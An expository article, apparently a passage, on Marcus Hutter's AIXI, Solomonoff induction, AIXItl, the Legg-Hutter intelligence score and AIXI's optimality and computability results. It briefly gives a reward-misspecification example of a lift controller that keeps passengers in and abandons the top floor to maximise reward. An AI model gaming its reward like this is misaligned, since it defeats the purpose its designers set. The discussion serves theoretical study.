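# Universal Artificial Intelligence and AIXI, and what their developers think about AI risk

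## Background: learning from reward and predicting with all computable explanations

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to get as much reward as possible in any world that a computer program could describe. Marcus Hutter published it in 2000, and it is the centre of a theory called Universal Artificial Intelligence (UAI). The definition assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody can build AIXI. People still draw different conclusions from it about machines that could be built. Some researchers think the formula shows that a powerful reward-seeker would harm the people running it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls the behaviour of an AIXI placed in human society "essentially unexplored terrain".

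People disagree about how much AIXI, a formula for a perfect reward-seeker, can teach us about machines that people can build. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of the formula, holds that agents which keep learning from reward over long periods approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, though it concedes that the claim needs more rigour. A commenter on its founding announcement accepted that such a series of agents can be defined on paper, but saw little reason to expect real systems to follow it. The commenter argued that engineers use reward as a signal to bring out behaviour they want, while AIXI solves a problem in which reward never had to serve that purpose.

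Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) worked out the method of prediction behind the theory. He was an American physicist by training who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he ran a one-man research company for decades (Gács and Vitányi, 2011, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*). Hutter built on Solomonoff's work while in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. He later moved to the Australian National University and in 2019 to DeepMind in London. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter at IDSIA and later co-founded DeepMind. Later students and co-authors include Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt, Michael Cohen and Cole Wyeth. These people are the theory's developers. The risk-focused researchers, who are outside this group, argue that superintelligence built by default methods would probably be catastrophic.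 Their best-known organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Nate Soares is its president. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes similar arguments.

### Actions, rewards and horizons

UAI describes everything an agent does as a loop. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a number called the reward. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise, and the game starts again with new coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the environment includes the toss and the payout. The observation is how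 the coins land, and the reward is either one dollar or nothing.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and with fair coins it is the best one, since it wins half the time and either other guess wins only a quarter of the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing one head wins only 18% of the rounds, while guessing two heads wins 81%. A player who doesn't know the bias at the start needs a policy that counts past heads and adjusts. UAI allows for this by letting the policy depend on the whole history, whereas much of control theory assumes that a summary of the present situation is enough.

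The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can, but this doesn't specify how far ahead to count. Legg compares two agents. One immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per step and keeps doing it. The other spends 90 steps looking for something better, averaging 0.1 per step, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first has 50 and the second has 19. Their totals are equal at step 162, and after 1,000 steps the first has 500 and the second has 919. Which agent did better depends on the horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts. Theorists often replace a sharp cut-off with a discount, which multiplies a reward by a constant factor below 1 for each step of delay. In this example the second agent does better only if the factor is above about 0.991.

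### Weighing explanations

The bent coins show why an agent of this kind has to learn. It does not know which environment it faces, and it must work that out from what it has seen. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do so in probability theory. It takes a set of hypotheses, a prior probability for each (its probability before any data), and the probability that each gives to the data, and it returns the updated probabilities:

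P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all the hypotheses, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. Suppose a coin is either fair, double-headed or double-tailed, each with prior probability 1/3, and it lands heads four times in a row. The probability of four heads is 1/16 for the fair coin, 1 for the double-headed coin and 0 for the double-tailed coin. In Legg's calculation, the updated probabilities are 16/17 for the double-headed hypothesis, 1/17 for the fair one and zero for the double-tailed one. The probability of heads on the fifth toss is the average of its probabilities under the three hypotheses, weighted by these updated probabilities, which is 33/34.

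Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. Giving every hypothesis the same probability is not neutral, because the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. A coin that may be "biased to heads, biased to tails, or fair" has a 1/3 chance of being fair, and one that may be "biased or fair" has a 1/2 chance, although the two lists cover the same possibilities. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal probabilities are impossible, because any positive probability added infinitely many times exceeds one.

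Two old principles suggest another way to divide the probability. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and Occam's razor favours the simplest of them. Given 1, 3, 5, 7, most people expect 9. Legg points out that the formula 2n − 1 + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits the same four numbers but makes the next one 33. People discount this formula because it is needlessly complicated. Turning that reaction into a prior requires a measure of complexity.

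Computer science provides one. A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the universal machine output it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter* episode, Hutter compared it to the shortest possible self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes the code to unpack it. An endless run of 1s has very low complexity because one short line of code prints it. The endless digits of π look random, but their complexity is also low, because a program that prints them is perhaps ten times as long as the one for the 1s. Choosing a different universal machine changes the number of bits by at most a constant.

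### Solomonoff induction

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) combined these ideas into a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. The modern version considers every program whose output starts with the data seen so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each of its bits. To predict the next bit, the method adds up the weights of the programs that print 0 next and, separately, the weights of those that print 1 next. The probability of each bit is its total divided by the sum of the two totals.

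Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one of 10 bits that prints 0 next and one of 15 bits that prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768. The first is 32 times the second, so 0 gets probability 32/33, about 97%, and 1 gets 1/33. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits, and later predictions depend only on the longer one. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite data, but most are so long that they hardly affect the prediction.

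The procedure is Bayes' rule with the universal prior, which gives the weights before any data have come in. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, the weights at each length would sum to one and the total would be infinite. Gács and Vitányi describe Solomonoff's first, ad hoc fix for this. Later versions use machines on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below one. The total is usually less than one because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the weights of the two continuations so that they sum to one, as in the example above.

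An equivalent form of the method handles chance explicitly by using probability distributions as hypotheses instead of programs that print a fixed output. It includes every distribution that a program can compute (strictly, a slightly larger class) and weights each by 2^(−K), where K is the distribution's Kolmogorov complexity. Legg reports that the two forms agree to within a constant factor. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the method comes to predict heads with a probability of 60%.

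### The convergence theorem

The main reason for taking the method seriously is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. It applies when a computable probability distribution generates the data. The squared differences between the method's forecast probabilities and the true ones then have a finite expected sum over the infinite sequence, at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the true distribution in bits. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected sum is at most about 347. Because the sum is finite, the errors must approach zero. For sequences without randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) bounds the number of wrong predictions at about 1.4 for each bit of a program that generates the sequence. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence that alternates random bits with binary digits of π. The forecasts approach one half on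 the random bits and certainty on the digits of π.

The proof uses the fact that the true distribution is in the mixture with weight 2^(−K), so the mixture gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. If forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture's total score falls short of the true distribution's by at most K bits, however long the sequence runs, and most of this shortfall comes early.

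Hutter said on the podcast that Solomonoff's claim to have solved the philosophical problem of induction is "essentially true". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts this for two reasons. First, the theorem assumes that a computable process generates the data, and it is hard to judge whether nature is like that. Hutter calls this assumption a plausible hypothesis, based on the form of known physical theories. Second, Sterkenburg doubts that favoring simplicity contributes to the method's success, because the guarantee of eventual success requires only that every computable source have some positive weight, and many priors that don't favor simplicity meet that condition. He is right about eventual success, but the weights still determine the bound on how much error the method may make before it has learned. A preference for short programs helps to the extent that short programs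 describe the world, and Hutter grants in the same interview that one has to assume a simple world first.

### Why no computer can run it

No program can carry out this method exactly. A short program might reproduce the data only after an extremely long run, and no general procedure can distinguish a slow program from one that will never finish. If we keep running more programs for longer, the estimated probabilities approach the right values, but we can never know how close they are.

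Cleverer programming would not remove the obstacle, as an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At each step, the program computes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and outputs a bit that was assigned one half or less. The predictor therefore never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half. Since every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence in this way, a predictor that learns all of them has to be uncomputable.

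Solomonoff regarded his method as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate, and approximations do get closer to it with more computing time. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, objects that a computable approximation loses the guarantee of convergence in every computable world, which was the reason for wanting the method. Sterkenburg adds that any working prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. We therefore learn very little from hearing that a real system "approximates Solomonoff induction" unless we also know how close it comes and on what kind of data.

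Solomonoff's predictor also makes forecasts that have no effect on what comes next, which suits some problems but not others. In his course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter notes that carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, but trading large quantities of stocks moves the market. Like the large trader, an agent in the reward loop affects what happens next, so it needs a way to choose actions as well as a way to predict.

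## What AIXI is and how it chooses an action

AIXI joins Solomonoff's predictor to a planner. The planner comes from sequential decision theory, which predates Hutter's work and gives the best policy for an agent that already knows how likely each consequence of its actions is. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter replaced those known probabilities with the universal prior. The name combines AI with ξ, the Greek letter xi, which is Hutter's symbol for the universal prior over environments. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also offered other readings, including "AI crossed with induction" and a Catalan word that he found carved on a church in Barcelona.

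### The equation

Hutter writes the simplest version of the agent in one line:

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces after each argmax, max and Σ show what it ranges over. The letters a, o and r stand for action, observation and reward, k is the current step, and m is the last step whose reward counts. An observation and its reward together form a percept. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

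The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long, as in Solomonoff's method, and U is the universal machine that runs it. Unlike in Solomonoff's method, q receives the agent's actions as input and prints a percept after each one, so it completely describes a possible world. The condition inside the last pair of braces admits only programs that print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when they receive the actions a₁ to aₘ. The steps before k have already happened, so a program that would have printed something else at any of them drops out of the sum permanently. AIXI has no other learning mechanism. For each imagined future from step k onwards, the sum gives the total weight of the programs that fit the past and would produce that future's percepts in response to its actions.

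Dividing these weights by the total weight of the programs that fit the past would turn them into probabilities. Hutter leaves the division out because it would scale every action's score by the same factor. As in Solomonoff's method, chance needs no special treatment.

The square brackets contain the quantity to maximise, which is the total reward from now until step m. Past rewards are not included, but they remain in the history as evidence about which world the agent is in.

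The alternating max and Σ are worked out backwards from the last step. For each possible action there, Σ averages the total reward over the percepts that might follow, and max keeps the highest average. One step earlier, Σ averages those highest values over the percepts that might come at that point, and max again keeps the highest result. This continues back to step k, where argmax returns the best action instead of its value. AIXI performs that action, receives a real percept, adds it to the history and repeats the calculation.

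On the podcast Hutter compared this to perfect play in chess. A player who could search to the end of the game would choose the best move, assuming the opponent always makes the worst reply for the player. Most of the world is indifferent, not hostile, so AIXI averages over possible replies instead of assuming the worst one. The average still covers hostile opponents if the history makes them likely. It also lets AIXI exploit a weak opponent, which the chess rule does not do because it assumes perfect replies.

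### A worked example

Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky action, which gives a reward of 1 every time in world A and 0 every time in world B. A 5-bit program describes world A, a 4-bit program describes world B, and no other program fits the history. The programs' weights are 1/32 and 1/16, so world A has probability 1/3 and world B has probability 2/3.

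With a horizon of 1, the risky action has an expected reward of 1/3, so the agent takes the safe action, which earns 0.5. With a horizon of 3, taking the safe action every time earns 1.5. If the agent starts with the risky action, then one time in three it receives 1, which means it is in world A, and it repeats the action for a total of 3. Two times in three it receives 0, which means it is in world B, and it switches to the safe action for the remaining two steps, for a total of 1. The expected total is (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1) ≈ 1.67, so the agent takes the risky action first.

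| Horizon | Safe throughout | Risky first, then whichever is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |

The order of max and Σ matters because the experiment is worth making only if later choices can depend on its result. An agent that had to fix all three actions in advance would expect 1 from three risky actions, 1.33 from one risky and two safe, and 1.5 from three safe, so it would never experiment.

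Many learning algorithms need a separate rule that makes them occasionally try unfamiliar actions. In AIXI, exploration follows from planning, and Hutter described it as "directly baked in". He gave the example of a doctor who wants to find out which of two treatments works better without harming too many patients. He said the Bayesian method gives the right amount of exploration in very simple settings like this one.

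How much AIXI explores depends on its prior and its horizon. In the example, with a horizon of h steps, the risky action is the better first move when the probability of world A is above 1/(h + 1). If the shortest program for world A were ten bits longer, the probability of A would fall to 1 in 2,049, and the agent would try the risky action only with a horizon above 2,048 steps. With a shorter horizon, it would take the safe action at every step and never learn whether the risky one was better, because the safe action gives no information about the risky one.

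A small change to world B stops the agent from exploring at all. Suppose a single risky action there ends all later reward. The first try then earns h with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is h/3, which is less than the h/2 from playing safe, whatever the value of h. Hutter stresses that the real world contains traps of this kind, such as one second of inattention while driving fast, but that most theory of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) assumes the agent can recover from its mistakes.

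### What the definition leaves open

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, but someone still has to choose several things before the equation gives a definite action. The sets of possible actions and percepts matter little, because any finite sets will do, though an agent that played noughts and crosses through a camera and a monitor would also have to learn to see and draw.

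The reference machine U matters more. In pure prediction, the data eventually outweigh the choice of machine, but in the example a few bits of program length can change the agent's action. If U gave world A the 4-bit program and world B the 5-bit one, A would have probability 2/3, and the agent would choose the risky action even with a horizon of 1. More data may not correct a bad choice of machine, because the agent's own actions determine which data it gets.

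Hutter regarded the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice. A fixed lifetime m is simple, but people rarely know in advance how long they will run a machine. A constant discount factor avoids the cut-off but introduces its own time scale. With a factor of 0.99, for example, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count. Whatever the time scale, some task requires looking further ahead. Hutter remarked that an agent that looks five steps ahead is a terrible chess player. If the discount instead falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the step number, the agent looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Hutter thinks people do something similar, since they seldom plan for more years than they have already lived.

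An infinite horizon without a discount can lead an agent to earn no reward at all. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work, where each working day earns a reward of 0 and each day of holiday earns 1. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer the agent lives, the longer the best plan delays the holiday, so an agent that lives forever keeps working and earns nothing. Hutter did not know whether choosing the horizon was a central problem for any AI system that plans, or a side issue that could be settled by picking a simple and very large number.

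The equation also takes the reward as given, so whoever builds the agent must decide where it comes from. This is easy for a board game, where the agent can get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Hutter showed how soon it becomes harder with the example of a lift controller, which he credits to Richard Sutton's textbook on reinforcement learning. If the controller loses reward only for the time people spend waiting at the doors, it picks everyone up and never lets anyone out. If time inside the lift counts as well, it stops serving the top floor, which has too few passengers to justify the trip. For a household robot, Hutter suggested that a person give the reward on the spot, as one trains a child. He expected this to work reasonably well while the robot remained below human level and to become "critical" at about that level. A variant by Orseau rewards the agent for how much it learns about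 the world, so it needs no external source of reward.

### Levels of incomputability

AIXI is incomputable because it uses Solomonoff's predictor, which is incomputable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) measures how incomputable AIXI is using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by the hypothetical help a computer would need to solve them.

A halting oracle is a device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever finish. Problems at the lowest level of the hierarchy, written Δ₁, don't require one, because a computer can run for a while, stop and give the right answer. To do the same at Δ₂, it would need a halting oracle. Without one, it can still keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when that has happened. Problems at this level are called limit computable. Δ₃ and Δ₄ require stronger oracles, which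 answer the halting question for machines that already have an oracle. Leike covers this subject in a chapter of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

Leike and Hutter placed the main versions of the agent at the following levels. Each level is an upper bound, meaning the problem is no harder than that.

| Agent | Finding the best action | Finding an action within a small margin of the best |
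|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops responding | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an infinite discounted horizon, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with an infinite discounted horizon, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The two columns differ because actions can tie. At a horizon of 2 in the worked example, both first moves are worth exactly 1. A program that only has improving estimates of these values may put one move slightly ahead, then the other, and switch between them forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this. The margin can shrink over time, so the agent loses little value. In 2012 Hutter had described AIXI's actions as limit computable. For a finite lifetime, the values of the actions are limit computable, but the best bound that Leike and Hutter found for choosing exactly between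 the actions is one level higher.

The infinite horizon caused another problem. A program that keeps running without printing any more percepts describes a world that ends, and the original definition of AIXI counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give the example of a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The second gives a tiny reward, after which the world continues without further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second. Identifying the histories that never end is also harder than solving the halting problem, and Leike and Hutter proved that on some reference machines even a near-best action is not limit computable under this definition. Their revised definition counts every reward, including those received before the world ends, and it brings near-best action back to Δ₂.

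They could not bring it down to Δ₁, and their proof resembles the example of the safe and risky actions. They construct a world in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if a certain program halts; if it doesn't, the world eventually ends. They choose a reference machine that assigns this world a large weight. An agent that always came within 1/9 of the best expected reward would have to pick correctly between the two actions for every program, so its choices would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

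In the same paper they argue that an ideal must be at least limit computable to be useful for guiding practical research, and they think the revised AIXI meets this requirement. The requirement is weak because, although a limit-computable agent has a program that can be stopped at any moment for a provisional answer, no one can say how long it must run before the answer is good. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) singles out reflective AIXI, a later variant from researchers at MIRI, as having a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. Reflective AIXI also has such a program.

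### AIXItl, a version with limits

Hutter's 2000 report already included AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and compute for at most t steps per action. Each program takes the history as input and returns an action and an estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action returned by the program with the highest estimate.

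AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate of its own expected reward, so an overestimate could lead it to choose a worse action. It therefore accepts only programs that provably never overestimate. Hutter's procedure first lists every bit string up to a chosen proof length and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its policy's true expected reward under the universal prior. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. At each time step, it runs them all on the history, stops any that exceed t computation steps and counts their estimates as zero. It then performs the action of the program with the highest estimate, which may be a different program at each time step.

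No program can calculate the true expected reward, but a program can approach it from below. Given enough time and long enough proofs, honest claims can therefore get as close to the true value as one likes. Hutter proved that AIXItl can justify claims at least as high as those of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof of honesty. If a program within those limits outperformed people and could prove its claims, AIXItl would match it.

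Choosing each action takes about t × 2^l steps. Even at a length of 100 bits, which is about twelve characters of text and too short for any interesting program, there are about 10^30 strings. If each took a microsecond to run, choosing a single action would take about three million times the present age of the universe. The search for proofs adds to this. It happens only once, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, which are typically much longer than the programs.

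Hutter lists other weaknesses of AIXItl. A program might act well but be unable to prove it in reasonable time. A program that takes over from another must continue a plan it did not begin, like a chess player who inherits someone else's position. He admitted that he seemed to have moved the problem of AI "just to a different level", though he considered reducing it to questions of computation real progress. On the podcast he said AIXItl was "way beyond any resources anybody will ever have". The construction proves that a computable agent with this guarantee exists, but it gives no insight into how to find good programs other than by trying everything.

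### A gold standard, and the objection from limited resources

Hutter presents AIXI as a standard for AI, not as something to build. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called it a "gold standard" and later "completely useless from a practical point of view". Wyeth and Hutter still describe it as a formal gold standard for general AI. Hutter prefers to compare it, again, with chess. The rule for perfect play requires too long a search to use directly, but programmers knew from it what their shortcuts had to approximate. Similarly, an engineer can replace AIXI's search for the shortest program with an ordinary data compressor, and its full planning tree with a sample of the branches. Programs built this way have learned small games. Hutter also suggested treating AIXI as the definition of intelligence. He and Legg later developed this idea into the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by its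 expected reward across all computable environments.

The most common objection to this is that intelligence is largely the skill of coping with limited resources, so a theory that assumes unlimited resources leaves out the main part of intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang has long held a similar view, defining intelligence as the ability to adapt when both knowledge and resources are insufficient. A person saves effort when recognising a face or choosing what to remember. AIXI keeps its whole history and considers every program and plan, so it never has to decide what deserves attention.

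Hutter gives the example of breaking the RSA cipher, which protects much internet traffic. RSA is hard to break because no one has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find the two prime numbers behind a very large public key. It is easy for AIXI, because a short program can find them by trying every possible factor, and AIXI ignores how long a program takes to run. The theory separates how much an agent must observe to learn something from how long it must calculate, and Hutter considered this separation one of its main insights.

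Hutter answered the objection on the podcast by saying that a notion of intelligence that ignores computing limits is extremely useful. One that included them would be even more useful, he said, "but we don't have that yet", and he thinks no attempt has been even halfway satisfactory. He noted that physicists accept theories whose equations are very hard to solve, and that philosophers who write about induction don't ask how long an inference takes. He has also argued that unlimited computing power would not make AI trivial. It would solve chess, because the rules define exactly what to calculate, but for driving a car someone must first state the problem precisely, and AIXI is an attempt to do that.

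This is a good defence of AIXI as a definition. We can define the best move in chess without saying how to find it, and the same may be true of action in general. It is a weaker defence of AIXI as a guide to how real machines will behave. Hutter himself says AIXI is optimal in the reward it collects per step but takes infinite time over each action, "and the world continues whether you want it or not". A real machine can't consider everything, so it needs habits and shortcuts, and the equation doesn't specify which ones it will have.

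The assumption of unlimited computation matters for AI risk partly because it affects self-improvement. A real machine could gain a great deal by making its own code faster, but an agent with unlimited computation has no such reason to rewrite itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this assumption the serious limitation even of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how that agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

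## Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible

Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible depends on how one measures intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a measure now known as the Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists. These stressed, for example, adapting to circumstances (Alfred Binet), solving new problems (W. V. Bingham), and achieving what one wants in life (Robert Sternberg). Legg and Hutter found that all ten describe an individual who deals with an outside world, succeeds or fails at something there, and can't know everything about it in advance. They condensed this into a single definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

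### The Legg-Hutter score

The formula follows that phrase closely:

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, π is the agent's policy, and μ is a computable environment. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The sum includes all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a limit that avoids having to choose a discount.

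As in the universal prior, simpler environments have more weight, because Legg and Hutter wanted the score to favour agents that use Occam's razor. A simple environment is one with a short description, which is not necessarily an easy one. For example, an elaborate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does has a long description, but any policy is perfect in it.

A high score doesn't guarantee success in a particular world. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds an intelligent player has worked this out and says yes again, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't seen the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

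The score ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly almost everywhere. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very well at chess but badly at nearly everything else, and chess has only a small weight in the score. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation therefore scores higher than Deep Blue. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one does better still, because it can discover, for instance, that alternating between two actions brings reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would rank. They thought the human brain might be too specialised for its own senses to score much above some learning programs.

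The score is incomputable because K is. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated programs, but Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that building a practical test is not straightforward.

The philosopher Ned Block objected to behavioural tests of intelligence by describing a machine that converses without intelligence, looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent produces its actions if it succeeds across a huge range of problems. Another objection is based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that problems don't count equally in their score. The score's preference for simplicity is therefore essential. *A Decision Theoretic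 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that preference but welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

### Why AIXI comes first

AIXI gets the highest possible score because it picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of rewards over all computable worlds, and the score is that same sum. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, world A had a weight of 1/32 and world B a weight of 1/16. Suppose the horizon is 3 and all rewards are divided by 3, so that no world gives more than 1 in total. Playing safe throughout earns 0.5 in either world, which contributes 0.5/32 + 0.5/16 ≈ 0.047 to the score. Trying the risky action first and then adapting earns 1 in world A and 1/3 in world B, which contributes 1/32 + (1/3)/16 ≈ 0.052. AIXI compared these same two quantities, apart from a constant factor, when it chose the risky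 action.

AIXI ranks first on the score because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. Its first place is therefore not separate evidence of its intelligence. The case for calling AIXI intelligent depends on the argument that the score captures what people mean by intelligence, and on any other proofs about how well AIXI performs.

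In 2008, there also seemed to be a good deal of other support for the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg cited proofs that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, and that AIXI's behaviour becomes optimal in any environment where a general agent's behaviour can become optimal. He considered these the strongest known results for a completely general agent.

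Legg and Hutter had also pointed out in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

### A prior that fixes the agent's behaviour

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI may never recover from a bad choice of universal Turing machine, although pure prediction does.

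For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.2 per step for as long as it stays put. Its prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to a world where any deviation reduces the reward to 0 forever, and 0.1 to a world where deviating raises it to 1 per step from then on. The expected reward per step is 0.2 for staying and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for deviating, so the agent stays. Staying gives 0.2 in both worlds, so the probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1 after a million steps. If deviating would in fact raise the reward to 1, the agent misses out on 0.8 per step and never finds out. A longer horizon doesn't help, because it multiplies the value of both choices by the same amount.

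Leike and Hutter's general construction works for any computable policy, however bad, that earns some reward. They define a world that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of worlds while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then mix this world with the usual prior in the ratio 1 to ε, for a small positive ε. The new prior is still universal because every computable world keeps some weight. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than ε. They call this a dogmatic prior because the agent follows an arbitrary policy, as if it were an ideology, to avoid "hell" (zero reward forever).

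A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even on easy problems. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the prior keeps AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per step, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin earns 1/2. This doesn't happen if AIXI's horizon is a single step, because a threat about the future then has no effect on it.

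Another bad machine makes every action equally good for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime. It requires each program to begin with one extra bit for every step of the agent's life. It uses these bits to scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program receives them. Averaged over all possible values of these bits, what the agent sees doesn't depend on what it does.

These constructions also undermine the score, because an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, and a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

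### Pareto optimality

AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result does not depend on the reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always does nothing, because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival beats the idle agent in some world, there must be a first point in that world where the two act differently. Another world is the same up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point and 0 forever if it does anything else. This world is computable, so it is in the class, and the rival does worse there. The same argument works for any policy and any rival.

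The proof that AIXI's behaviour becomes optimal wherever possible is also limited in scope. It applies only when the agent's prior covers a class of environments for which a single policy can learn to do well in all of them. No policy can do this for the class of all computable environments, because two worlds can look identical until the agent makes an irreversible choice that is right in one and wrong in the other. Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the reference machine, and that AIXI was a "relative theory of intelligence".

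### Acting optimally in the end

Under a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, early mistakes don't count against an agent. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that any agent could obtain from the same position. Lattimore and Hutter distinguished two forms of this standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). In the strong form, the shortfall itself must go to zero, while in the weak form only its average over time must. An agent can therefore meet the weak form while exploring forever at a falling rate.

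AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the weak sense, because it can stop exploring too early. Orseau showed this in 2010, disproving Hutter's conjecture that it was.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example without a threat of hell. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving one from the start, and spreads the rest over later starting steps. The agent's discount factor is 0.9. At first, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per step, so it explores. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward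 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent gets half of what it could from then on.

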